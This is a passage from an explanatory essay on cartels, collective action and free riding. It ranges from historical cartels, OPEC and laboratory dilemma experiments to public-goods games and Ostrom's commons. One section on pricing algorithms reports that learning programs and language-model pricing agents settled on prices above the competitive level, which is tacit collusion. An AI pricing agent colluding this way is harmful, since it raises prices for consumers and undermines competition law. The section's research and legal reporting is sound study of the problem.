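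The breakdown of a bromine cartel comes close to a clean test of whether the threat of punishment matters. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical and a group of German producers had divided the world bromine market. When the war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer punish Dow by selling in its territory. Levenstein and Suslow recount that Dow then began exporting to the regions reserved for the Germans. The repeated dilemma predicts this response. Levenstein's study of the industry's records from 1885 to 1914, *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, found that several factors in the theory also mattered in practice, including discount rates, information and the means of punishment.

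### Monitoring, compensation and talk

Successful cartels seldom rely on price wars alone, which are expensive for every member, and prefer to monitor who is selling what. In seven of the nineteen industries in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies, a joint sales agency sold the members' output, so they had little opportunity to offer secret discounts. Some European cartels sent their sales figures to a Swiss company called Fides, which returned industry totals to the members. Cartels in industries with many firms nearly always worked through a trade association.

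Some arrangements removed the gain from cheating. Producers of citric acid, who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, exchanged sales figures every month. A company that had exceeded its quota by the end of the year had to buy acid from one that had fallen short of its own. This lowers T, and if the transfer is large enough, T falls below R and the firms are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm could still refuse to pay, so the arrangement needs some threat to enforce it.

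In the electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s, managers used a formula based on the phases of the moon to decide which firm's turn it was to win switchgear orders. The turn passed to another firm every two weeks. This worked because the orders were small and frequent, so a firm that lost one could expect another soon. It would not have worked for turbine generators, where a single order could make up a year's sales, so the firms had to negotiate over each of those orders individually.

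Large buyers did not always undermine cartels as Stigler expected. In five of the nineteen industries, customers tried to break the cartel. Buyers of rayon, for example, spread rumours that some producers were already cheating. But Kellogg, Quaker Oats and Tyson Foods don't seem to have tried to break up the vitamin cartel they bought from in the 1990s. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that a large buyer may tolerate a cartel if it can pass on the cost, or if it gets a better price than its smaller competitors.

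The most detailed evidence about how cartel members communicate comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s. The economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied notes from its weekly meetings in a 2001 article. The refiners agreed to standardise their terms of sale, so that any price cut would be easy to see, but did not agree directly on prices or output. Some members then found ways to cheat that the rules did not cover, and the others responded by adding rules case by case.

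At the meetings the refiners also explained actions that others might have mistaken for cheating. In Green and Porter's model, low prices lead to a price war because the firms have no other way to deter cheating, but the refiners could first discuss what had happened. When they found cheating, they usually retaliated only mildly, for instance by matching the cheat's terms. This is hard to reconcile with grim trigger, or with any theory in which harsh punishment ensures that nobody cheats. The threat of harsher punishment may still have helped deter cheating, but the refiners evidently thought an occasional violation was worth tolerating.

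Cartels seem to get better at colluding with practice. Swedish brewers spent a decade in mostly fruitless negotiations before they formed a cartel in 1894 with a better system of control. The one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. Two statistical studies that Levenstein and Suslow cite also found that cartels lasted longer in industries where firms had colluded before, though one of the results was weak. Players in the standard repeated game don't need to learn in this way, because they understand the whole game from the start.

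### OPEC

The governments in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) try to influence the price of oil by agreeing on how much to produce. Competition authorities cannot forbid their agreements and courts cannot enforce them, as was the case with the railways' agreements in the 1880s. Each member gains by exceeding its quota if the others keep to theirs, and the others can punish it only by producing more themselves.

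Saudi Arabia has often acted as the "swing producer", cutting its output to support the price of oil when others do not. Between 1981 and 1985 its production fell by roughly two thirds, while other producers sold at the prices its cuts supported. It then abandoned the policy and raised output, and in 1986 the price roughly halved. A well owner who holds the price at $60 while a rival expands faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Saudi Arabia's size mattered, because a small producer could not have supported the price for so long or brought it down.

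Levenstein and Suslow leave OPEC out of their survey because they think the usual economic models are inadequate for cartels run by states. Governments may want economic stability at home and political influence abroad as well as profit, and they can put pressure on one another in ways that companies can't. A government that pumps more than its quota might therefore be a defector in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might be playing a different game. We can't tell which from the production figures alone, just as we couldn't tell from Tucker's fines whether a prisoner would feel guilty.

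### Experiments with more players

Laboratory experiments on oligopoly, in which researchers set the payoffs themselves, have generally found that pairs of players often collude, groups of three sometimes do, and larger groups rarely do unless they can talk. One team summed up its results as "two are few and four are many". But in most of these experiments, adding players also raised the discount factor needed for cooperation, so it was hard to tell whether larger groups failed because cooperation was no longer an equilibrium or because the players could not reach it.

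Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, separated the two explanations. They had students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In every group size, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Because T, R and P didn't change with group size, the threshold for grim trigger was always 1/2. Players could switch moves at any time, and games ended at random after a minute on average. With each tenth of a second treated as a round, the discount factor was about 0.998, far above the threshold.

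Cooperation still fell steadily as the groups grew. Across the three sets of payoffs, players cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs and 13 percent of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more during a session, but larger groups did not. In groups of four or more, players almost never all cooperated at once.

The likely reason is that players doubt the others will cooperate. Suppose that each player chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection. A single defector ends cooperation under grim trigger, so a player in a group of nine needs all eight others to choose it. If each does so with probability 1/2, the chance that all of them will is 1/2 in a pair but only 1/256 in a group of nine. With the basic payoffs, for grim trigger to be the better choice, the probability that each other player chooses it must be at least about 0.2 percent in a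 pair and 45 percent in a group of nine.

This explains why cooperation fell as the groups grew, but it doesn't fully explain the low rates. Even in groups of nine, a player who thought each of the others had a 50 percent chance of choosing grim trigger would have done better to choose it too. So the players must have been more pessimistic than that, or not reasoning in this way. In another recent experiment, by Marta Boczoń and colleagues, communication helped players overcome such doubts, which fits the importance of meetings and trade associations in real cartels.

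Martínez-Martínez and Normann also ran sessions in which players could choose any degree of cooperation on a slider. Cooperation fell sharply. Players could have started with a little cooperation and built up, but few were willing to raise their level first and wait for others to follow. Real firms can nearly always choose among many prices and outputs, so experiments with only two moves may make tacit collusion look easier than it is.

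### Pricing algorithms

Many firms now let software set their prices. A program can monitor rivals' prices constantly and respond to a cut within minutes, which shortens the "round" in the threshold formula and leaves a cheat less time to profit. It is harder to say whether programs can come to collude without anyone intending it.

In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The programs began with no knowledge of the market and could communicate only through their prices, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut, the other lowered its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds, a pattern resembling a short price war followed by forgiveness.

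Other economists doubt that punishment keeps such prices high. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that learn only from the prices they have charged tend to settle on high ones, while programs that also calculate what they would have earned at other prices end up much closer to the competitive level. A high price may therefore mean only that the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. A better-informed rival could test this, because it would gain by undercutting programs that had merely failed to learn, but not programs that would punish it. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on language models reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

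The law has dealt mainly with pricing software that competitors share. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would limit the use of such data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from one company, holding that their separate decisions to buy it did not in themselves restrain competition. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. Programs like those in Calvano's simulations seem to fall outside these rules, since separate firms use them without sharing data or making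 any agreement.

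## Is paying for a shared good a prisoner's dilemma?

David Hume wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that two neighbours who own a meadow together can agree to drain it, but a thousand owners can't. Each of the two knows that failing to do his part will mean "the abandoning the whole project". A thousand owners find it harder to make a plan, and each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the passage as an early and explicit account of free riding.

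Hume gave no figures, but suppose that draining the meadow costs £100 and adds £160 to the value of the hay, and that half a ditch brings half the benefit. If each neighbour pays £50, each gains £30. If only one pays, the extra hay is worth £40 to each, so the one who paid loses £10 and the other gains £40. If neither pays, neither gains anything. T is 40, R is 30, P is 0 and S is −10, so two neighbours who had to choose once, without seeing each other's choice, would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Hume's neighbours do better because they can watch each other dig, and either can stop as soon as the other does. Neither can then be left paying alone, so either both gain £30 or both gain nothing.

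Suppose that a thousand people own a meadow 500 times as large. Each still has to pay £50, and if everyone pays, each ends up £30 better off. If one owner refuses, the ditch is slightly too short and the hay is worth £80 less, but his share of that loss is only 8 pence. The other owners could threaten to stop digging, but he has little reason to believe them, because each would be giving up £30 to punish him for a loss of 8 pence.

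### Group size and selective incentives

Olson made this the basis of a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Social scientists had often assumed that a group would act on its common interest, much as a person acts on their own. Olson argued that a member of a large group bears the whole cost of a contribution but gets only a small fraction of the benefit. He added that large groups cost more to organise and that nobody in them notices one missing contributor. So a few steel companies may lobby hard for a tariff, while the millions of people who pay slightly more for their cars do nothing.

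Some groups escape the problem because one member has a large enough stake. If one of Hume's two neighbours owned 70 percent of the meadow, he would gain £112 from a ditch that cost £100, and would dig it even if he had to pay for all of it. Olson called such a group "privileged". The large owner is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because paying is better for him whatever his neighbour does. The small owner can let him pay for the whole ditch, much as other oil producers let Saudi Arabia support the price in the early 1980s.

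Large groups usually need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards for people who contribute or penalties for people who don't. A trade union may win higher wages for everyone in a trade, but it can offer cheap insurance only to its members. Some workers then join for the insurance, and their fees also pay for the wage bargaining. Each of the thousand meadow owners would need an incentive worth at least £49.92. Somebody has to organise and fund these incentives, though, which is also work for the common benefit. A union that funds its bargaining from insurance sales could lose customers to an insurer without that expense, unless the union can supply insurance more cheaply.

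### The four-person token game

Economists usually study free riding with a simple game. Four people hold 20 tokens each and decide separately how many to put into a common pot. For every token in the pot, each of the four receives 0.4 tokens, including those who gave nothing. This 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, which is what each member of the group, the giver included, receives from one unit contributed. Someone who gives g tokens when the group gives G in total ends up with

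20 − g + 0.4G.

If each person gives either everything or nothing, the payoffs are as follows:

| Number of others who give | Payoff from giving 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player 12 more in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. Yet each player ends up with 32 if all four give and only 20 if all four keep their tokens. A lone free rider gets 44 and leaves the three givers with 24 each, while a lone giver gets only 8. A free rider does better than the 32 he would get if everyone gave, as long as at least two others give.

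Giving nothing is still the dominant choice when people can give only some of their tokens, because the giver loses 0.6 on each token however many anyone else gives. The two well owners, by contrast, had no dominant output once they could choose freely how much to produce.

The same reasoning works for a group of n people with a marginal per capita return of a:

- If one person gives one more token, that person's payoff changes by a − 1. This is a loss if a < 1.
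- If everyone gives one more token, each person's payoff changes by na − 1. This is a gain if a > 1/n.
- The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when **1/n < a < 1**.

With four people, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if each token given returns between 0.25 and 1 token to each person. If the return were 0.2 and everyone gave all 20 of their tokens, each would get back 16, so they would be better off keeping them. If it were 1.2, even a completely selfish person would give all 20.

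This condition also helps show when Olson is right about group size. Each pound spent on the meadow produces £1.60 worth of hay, which the owners divide, so the return to each is 0.8 with two owners and 0.0016 with a thousand. But some goods, such as the light from a lighthouse, aren't divided among their users. If forty people play the token game and each still receives 0.4 per token, a giver loses 0.6 per token as before. If they all give their 20 tokens, each receives 320. A larger group may still be harder to organise, but the temptation to free-ride is no stronger and the gain from cooperating is much larger.

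CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*, a textbook chapter, has a milder example. Four farmers can each pay $10 towards an irrigation project, and every payment raises the yield of all four farms by $8. Each farmer gains nothing if nobody pays and $22 if all pay, but a farmer who alone refuses gains $24. A farmer gets back only $0.80 of each dollar they pay, a marginal per capita return of 0.8, so farmers who care only about their own income are in a prisoner's dilemma.

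Modest concern for others would be enough to end the dilemma. A farmer who pays loses $2 and brings the other three $24 in total, so she would pay if she valued a neighbour's dollar at a twelfth of her own. In the token game, a giver loses 0.6 and the others gain 1.2, so a player would have to value another person's token at half of her own before she would give.

People can free-ride on a good that isn't public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tax-funded health service. A hospital could turn away people who hadn't paid, and a bed that one patient occupies isn't available to another. But as long as the service treats everyone, people may be tempted to evade the taxes that pay for it.

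### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

In the token game, every contribution adds the same amount, but many real goods, such as bridges, are useless until they are finished. Suppose four households want a footbridge that any two of them can build in a day. Each household values the bridge at 30 and a day of its own work at 10. A third or fourth worker adds nothing, and a household that works alone wastes its day.

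| Number of other households that work | Payoff from working | Payoff from staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 30 |

A household does better by working only if exactly one other household works, so neither choice is dominant and this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Leaving aside random choices, there are seven equilibria, one in which nobody works and six in which a different pair of households builds the bridge. It would be wasteful for everyone to work, since the four households get 80 in total if they all work and 100 if only two do.

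The game depends on how many households are needed to build the bridge. If one could build it alone, the game would resemble chicken. Each household would hope that another would volunteer, but one that expected no volunteers would gain 20 by doing the work itself. If all four were needed, the game would resemble a stag hunt, because each household would want to work if it was sure the other three would too.

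Hampton (1987), in *Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods*, objected to the "persistent tendency" to identify free riding with the prisoner's dilemma. As Sollars (2003) explains, she argued that a good produced in a single step often creates a different game, the battle of the sexes. In that game, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but they disagree about where to go. The four households would all rather have some pair build the bridge than have no bridge, but each prefers the pairs that leave it out. Once they have settled on a pair, neither member gains by staying at home, because then there would be no bridge. Hampton still called this a free-rider problem, because people try to take advantage of others' willingness to contribute, and this can prevent the good from being produced.

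In *Chickens, Whales, and Lumpy Goods* (1982), the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward treated many problems of providing shared goods as games of chicken, in which players gain by committing early to doing nothing. A household might arrange to be away on the day of the work so that others have to build the bridge, but if three households do this, the bridge doesn't get built. Taylor and Ward thought many environmental problems were of this kind, because a lake or fishery can often withstand heavy use up to some critical level and then collapse. Taylor also argued that people can often cooperate without a government.

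Whether Hampton's or Taylor and Ward's description fits better seems to depend on what people can do before they contribute. Households that can meet and draw lots may settle on a pair to do the work. If they can't meet, or if one of them can leave before the meeting, the race to avoid the work is a more serious danger.

Large groups face a further difficulty, because one person's contribution is unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose that a bigger bridge needs 500 workers from 1,000 households. One household's work matters only if exactly 499 of the other 999 work. If each of them is as likely to work as to stay at home, the chance of this is about 2.5 percent. A household that works therefore gives up 10 for an expected benefit of 0.76. Voters face the same calculation. By one estimate, even in a closely contested state, a single vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an American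 presidential election.

So in a large group whose members can't see what others are doing, a threshold good can create nearly the same temptation as the token game. But it isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. If exactly 500 households sign up and each believes the other 499 will turn up, each has a good reason to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about policing. A person may prefer not to help pay for a police force that millions of others support, but would join a local patrol if there were no police. Refusing to contribute therefore isn't a dominant strategy, even though the police force has a free-rider problem.

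### Goods as strong as their weakest part

A sea wall protects the land behind it only up to the height of its lowest section. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island called Anarchia, where each landowner builds the wall along his own stretch of coast and the sea floods the whole island if it gets over any part. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* reproduces a simple version with two owners. Building costs each owner 1, and each gets a benefit of 2 if both build.

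| | Second owner builds | Second owner doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner builds** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **First owner doesn't build** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Neither owner can free-ride, because if one of them doesn't build, both are flooded. There are three equilibria, in which both build, neither builds, or each builds with probability one half. Hirshleifer and his co-author thought it "sensible" for both to build, but this is less obvious when there are many owners. With two, an owner should build if he thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to build. With ten, he should build only if he thinks each of the other nine is more than about 93 percent likely to, assuming they decide independently.

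Hirshleifer suggested that disasters often create this kind of problem, because a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part, and that this could explain why people are often unusually unselfish during them. Best-shot goods are the opposite extreme, where only the best single effort counts, as in a search that succeeds as soon as one person finds the answer. In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot ones, as theory predicts.

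Brooks objects that nothing stops a worried owner from building a wall around his own land. If a square island is divided down the middle, each owner's coastline is as long as two sides of the square, and a wall around his whole plot would be as long as three. If one owner encloses his plot, his neighbour can use the inner wall and needs to build only along the coast. Together they build five lengths of wall, when four would have been enough to wall the whole coast. For Brooks, part of the gain from acting together is that it takes less wall.

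This option can remove the stag hunt. Suppose two lengths of wall cost 1, three cost 1.5, and protection is worth 2. An owner who encloses his plot is sure to gain 0.5, so he has no reason to build nothing. If each owner realises this about the other, both can safely build along the coast alone, and each gains 1. But if protection is worth less than 1.5, enclosing a single plot costs more than it is worth, and the stag hunt returns.

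### Garrett Hardin's pasture

Some shared goods require people to refrain from doing something rather than to pay. In 1916 the economist Vilfredo Pareto described a community in which everyone benefits if nobody does a certain thing. If one member starts doing it, the community loses very little, and that member gains far more than his share of the loss.

The best-known case is the shared pasture in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where herders may graze as many animals as they like. Each herder receives the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage, so they all keep adding animals. Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Naked Capitalism's *Elinor Ostrom on the Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2014) points out that he didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma by name, though his herders seem to be in one.

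Their problem differs importantly from the token game. Suppose ten herders each have one cow, which they can graze on the pasture or keep at home. Grazing it is worth 10 to the owner. If C cows graze, every herder loses C²/8 from the damage, including those who kept their cows at home, perhaps because the bare soil washes onto everyone's fields. The tenth cow brings its owner 10 and adds about 2.4 to his own loss, and earlier cows add even less, so grazing is the dominant strategy. But when all ten cows graze, each herder ends up with a net loss of 2.5, and all would prefer an empty pasture.

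| Cows on the pasture | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain to the ten herders | 0 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 | −25 |

In the token game, each person who gives all 20 tokens raises the group's total by 12, so the group does best when everyone gives. The herders do best with four cows on the pasture and six at home.

The herders would then have to decide whose cows may graze. The four owners gain 8 each and the other six herders lose 2 each, so those six would rather have an empty pasture. If the herders take turns, each grazing a cow in four years out of ten, each gains 2 a year on average. A four-cow limit is harder to state and check than a ban on grazing, because it needs a count and a rota. The households with the footbridge had a similar problem, but each herder also does better by breaking whatever rule they agree on, whether or not the others keep it.

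### Is the dilemma at the core of these problems?

The political scientist Russell Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, equated Olson's problem with a prisoner's dilemma for many players. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on free riding followed him, but the current version describes the dilemma as only one of the structures that can cause free riding.

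The word "agreeable" in Hardin's title fits the token game well, because the four players can readily agree that they would like everyone to give, even though each would do better by not giving. If they could vote on who must give, a proposal that everyone give all their tokens would win by four votes to none against a proposal that nobody give, or that only one person give. It would win by three to one against a proposal that lets one person off, and would tie with a proposal that lets two people off.

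The dilemma is arguably the hardest part of most such problems, even if many of them formally have another structure. People in a stag hunt need only enough trust, and people who need a volunteer may get one because somebody can't bear to go without. But someone who gains by not paying, even when sure that everyone else will pay, has no such reason to contribute. In large groups that need a minimum number of contributors, people face much the same temptation not to pay, as the 1,000 households did.

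The weakness of this argument is that people usually assume the payoffs instead of measuring them. An experimenter can set the marginal per capita return at 0.4, but nobody can observe it directly in a village meadow. If the meadow is still wet, the owners may be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they may also doubt one another's promises or disagree about who should dig, or the extra hay may not be worth the cost of the ditch. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, people can also misjudge their own interests, so they may free-ride even when they would gain by paying.

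An owner who would pay if he were sure all the others would isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and this affects which remedies work. A promise to refund everyone if too few people contribute can help get the footbridge built, because no household risks wasting its contribution. In the token game, the same promise doesn't stop a player from letting others give if the target can be met without him.

An agreement under which nobody contributes tokens unless all four players sign would work better. If the other three have signed, a player gets 32 by signing and 20 by refusing, so he no longer gains by staying out. But if a thousand owners tried this with their meadow, one owner who was stubborn or couldn't be found would stop the project.

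## Do people and communities free-ride as the model predicts?

In the token game, someone who cares only about money keeps all 20 tokens whatever the others do, but most people give some away. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the early experiments found that people usually gave about half of what they had at first, and less as they repeated the game. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found the same pattern in 237 published games with 17,940 players. On average, players gave 49 percent of their tokens in the first round, and contributions fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, they would still be giving more than a quarter of their tokens in the tenth round, when many experiments end.

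The prediction of free-riding is badly wrong at first but becomes more accurate as players repeat the game. Economists disagree about why. Players may want to cooperate but become discouraged when others give less than they do, or they may not realise at first that giving costs them money.

### People who give if others do

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr tried to measure how many people are willing to give if others do. They had 44 students in Zurich play the four-person token game once. Each student chose a fixed amount to give, then filled in a table with the amount they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then selected one member of each group, whose table determined their contribution, while the other three gave their fixed amounts. Any table might affect real payments,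 so a student who cared only about money should have written zero in every row.

Thirteen students free-rode as the model predicts. Twenty-two, whom economists call conditional cooperators, gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give somewhat less. Six students gave more as the others' average rose to about 10 tokens, then less as it rose further. Later experiments with the same method have had similar results. A 2018 review by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk classed 61 percent of people as conditional cooperators and 19 percent as free riders. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) uses the review as a benchmark.

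This mixture could make contributions fall even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose that three players each give the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round, and a fourth never gives anything. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they each give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. Without the free rider, they would keep giving 10. Real contributions fall much more slowly, so real players must be more forgiving.

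### Punishment by fellow players

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players of the token game fine one another. After each round, players saw what each of the others had given, without names, and could assign anyone up to ten points. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that round. Assigning one point cost 1 token and two cost 2, but the price then rose faster, up to 30 tokens for ten points.

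Three points are enough to make free riding unprofitable. A player who keeps his 20 tokens while the others give theirs earns 44, but three points reduce this to 30.8, less than the 32 he would have earned by giving. The three givers can impose this fine for one token each, but each would save that token by leaving the punishment to the other two, so punishing is itself a public good. In some sessions, the researchers also reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher was very unlikely to meet the offender again. Selfish players would never pay to punish anyone under these conditions, and if everyone knew this, the threat of fines would have no effect.

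Players punished anyway, and more heavily the further someone fell below the group's standard. Without fines, between 53 and 75 percent of players gave nothing in the last round. With fines, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens. In groups that stayed together for all ten rounds, 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the last one.

Fines also destroy tokens, and they don't always fall on free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported on similar games in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, players often fined people who gave more than they did. Fines raised contributions much less in those cities.

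### Confusion or concern for others?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues argue that much of the giving in these games comes from misunderstanding. In an experiment he published in 2016 with Claire El Mouden and Stuart West, people filled in the Zurich table for a game with three computers, knowing that nobody else would benefit. About half still gave more when the computers gave more, which a wish to be fair can hardly explain.

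*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment with 616 people at the University of Lausanne. Participants first played one round with computers that chose at random, and 82 percent gave something. On average they gave 41 percent of their tokens, slightly less than the 47 percent they gave in their first round with other people.

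The researchers then varied what players learned after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 47 to 29 percent in groups that saw only what the others had given, and from 49 to 18 percent in groups that saw only their own earnings. Seeing what others gave made no significant difference compared with seeing nothing, although conditional cooperators should react to it. Showing players their earnings as well made contributions fall faster, even though players who understood the game could have worked these out themselves. Afterwards, 54 percent of those surveyed said their main motive had been to make as much money as possible, and 28 percent said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

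Burton-Chellew and West looked for signs of the same learning in their 237 published games. In the token game, a player's own choice can change his earnings by 12 tokens, while the choices of the other three can change them by 24. He controls a third of the variation in his earnings and can notice fairly soon that giving lowers them. In a group of twelve with the same return per token, he controls only 12 percent, and variation in his groupmates' giving hides the loss. Contributions fell faster in games where players controlled more of their own earnings, as we would expect if they were learning this way.

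This pattern alone doesn't settle the matter, because a token does more good in a larger group if the return to each member stays the same, so people who care about others have more reason to keep giving there. Stronger evidence comes from ten games in which each token returned more than a token to the giver. Both selfish and generous players should have given everything, but on average they began by giving only 66 percent.

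Other researchers have tried to remove the confusion to see whether people still give. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some players which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. This information did not significantly change how much they gave. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required players to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before starting. By their measure, at most 4 percent of players then misunderstood the game. They concluded that giving to people mainly reflects social preferences, and suggested that players may apply ordinary social norms even to computers.

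Two groups of critics replied within months. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that 74 percent of the players in one of Wang's two experiments still gave the wrong answer to a question from the 2016 study. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that Wang's team had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions, and that the team's players still gave a substantial amount to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang, Li and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

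Much of this dispute arises because the two studies asked similar but different questions. Wang's team asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the other three give 30 tokens in total. The 2016 study asked whether the amount that earns the most depends on what the others give. A player can correctly answer "nothing" to Wang's question without realising that giving nothing earns the most whatever the others give, which is what makes it a dominant strategy. Some of Wang's players may therefore have thought they were in something like a stag hunt.

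The method may also encourage matching. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people fill in the table twice for *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*. They warn that a confused player may take a list of other people's contributions as a hint. All this suggests that the Zurich results overstate how many people care about fairness, but nobody has established by how much. Confusion also explains giving better than punishment, because a player who pays a token to fine a stranger can see the cost.

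### Newer experiments

Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people to see how individual players changed course during a game. They classed 21 percent as "switchers", who moved back and forth between giving a lot and giving little, with about an even chance of changing in each round. Switchers made up 41 percent of players in seven-round games and none of those in thirty-round games. They suggest that some players need time to settle on a strategy, and that groups should be patient with a brief defection because it may soon reverse. But we would also expect switching from people who are still working out the rules.

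In villages, the decline can be much smaller. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people from 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in groups of five. Each player received 12 lempiras a round, in an area where a typical rural income is about 50 lempiras a day. The researchers doubled whatever the group gave and divided it equally, so each lempira returned 0.4 to the giver, as in the token game. The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, but nearly as many gave everything at the end as at the beginning.

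Although average giving fell only slightly, players increasingly divided into high and low givers after the third round, and those who dropped to a low level seldom recovered. Giving usually ended high in groups where about 60 percent of members gave more than the average in the early rounds. The researchers estimate that when the rest of the group gave one lempira more, a player gave about one more in the next round. This looks like conditional cooperation, though the villagers didn't know how many rounds they would play, so some may have given in the hope of getting more back later.

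Knowing who is in the group doesn't necessarily increase cooperation. *Disclosing Group Members’ Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) reports a one-round game in Namibian villages in which people gave less when they knew who their partners were than when they didn't. Nobody could see what anyone else gave in either case. To cooperate, neighbours who know one another may still need to see what each of them contributes.

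### Ostrom's objection

In most of these experiments, the players can't change the rules the researcher sets, and Garrett Hardin's herders can't change theirs either. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that such models treat constraints as fixed when communities can often change them. People who share a pasture can talk, agree on a limit, appoint a guard and fine offenders. In her Nobel lecture, quoted by Naked Capitalism, she noted that the police deliberately keep prisoners apart, but "users of a common-pool resource are not so limited". Like a public good, a common-pool resource is hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves less for others.

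Ostrom did not think communities always succeed. She wrote that people's ability to change their situation varies from place to place, so researchers have to study actual cases. FAO's *The unregulated common property* adds that users of a commons may meet repeatedly, or may face payoffs that differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma.

Ostrom compared commons that had lasted for generations with others that were fragile or had failed. She found eight features, which she called design principles, in most of the lasting ones:

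1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. A first offence costs little, and repeated or serious offences cost more.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
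7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups manage their own parts within a wider organisation.

### A Swiss grazing commons

One of Ostrom's main cases was Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. Families there own their fields and hay meadows privately but share the summer pasture high on the mountain. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to manage their common lands, and a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they can feed through the winter. Outsiders who buy land in the village do not gain grazing rights.

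The winter rule limits the herd without requiring the villagers to agree on a number every year. It is also easy to check, because the villagers count the cows on the way up to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many, and kept half of the fine.

Hardin's pasture with ten herders shows how large such a fine must be. The group does best with four cows. If a herder secretly adds a fifth, he gains 10 and loses about 1.1 from the extra damage, for a net gain of about 8.9. A fine of 9 would be enough if the official caught every offender. If he caught only half, it would have to be about 18. The official would then earn 9 for each offender he fined, which gives him a reason to go up and look.

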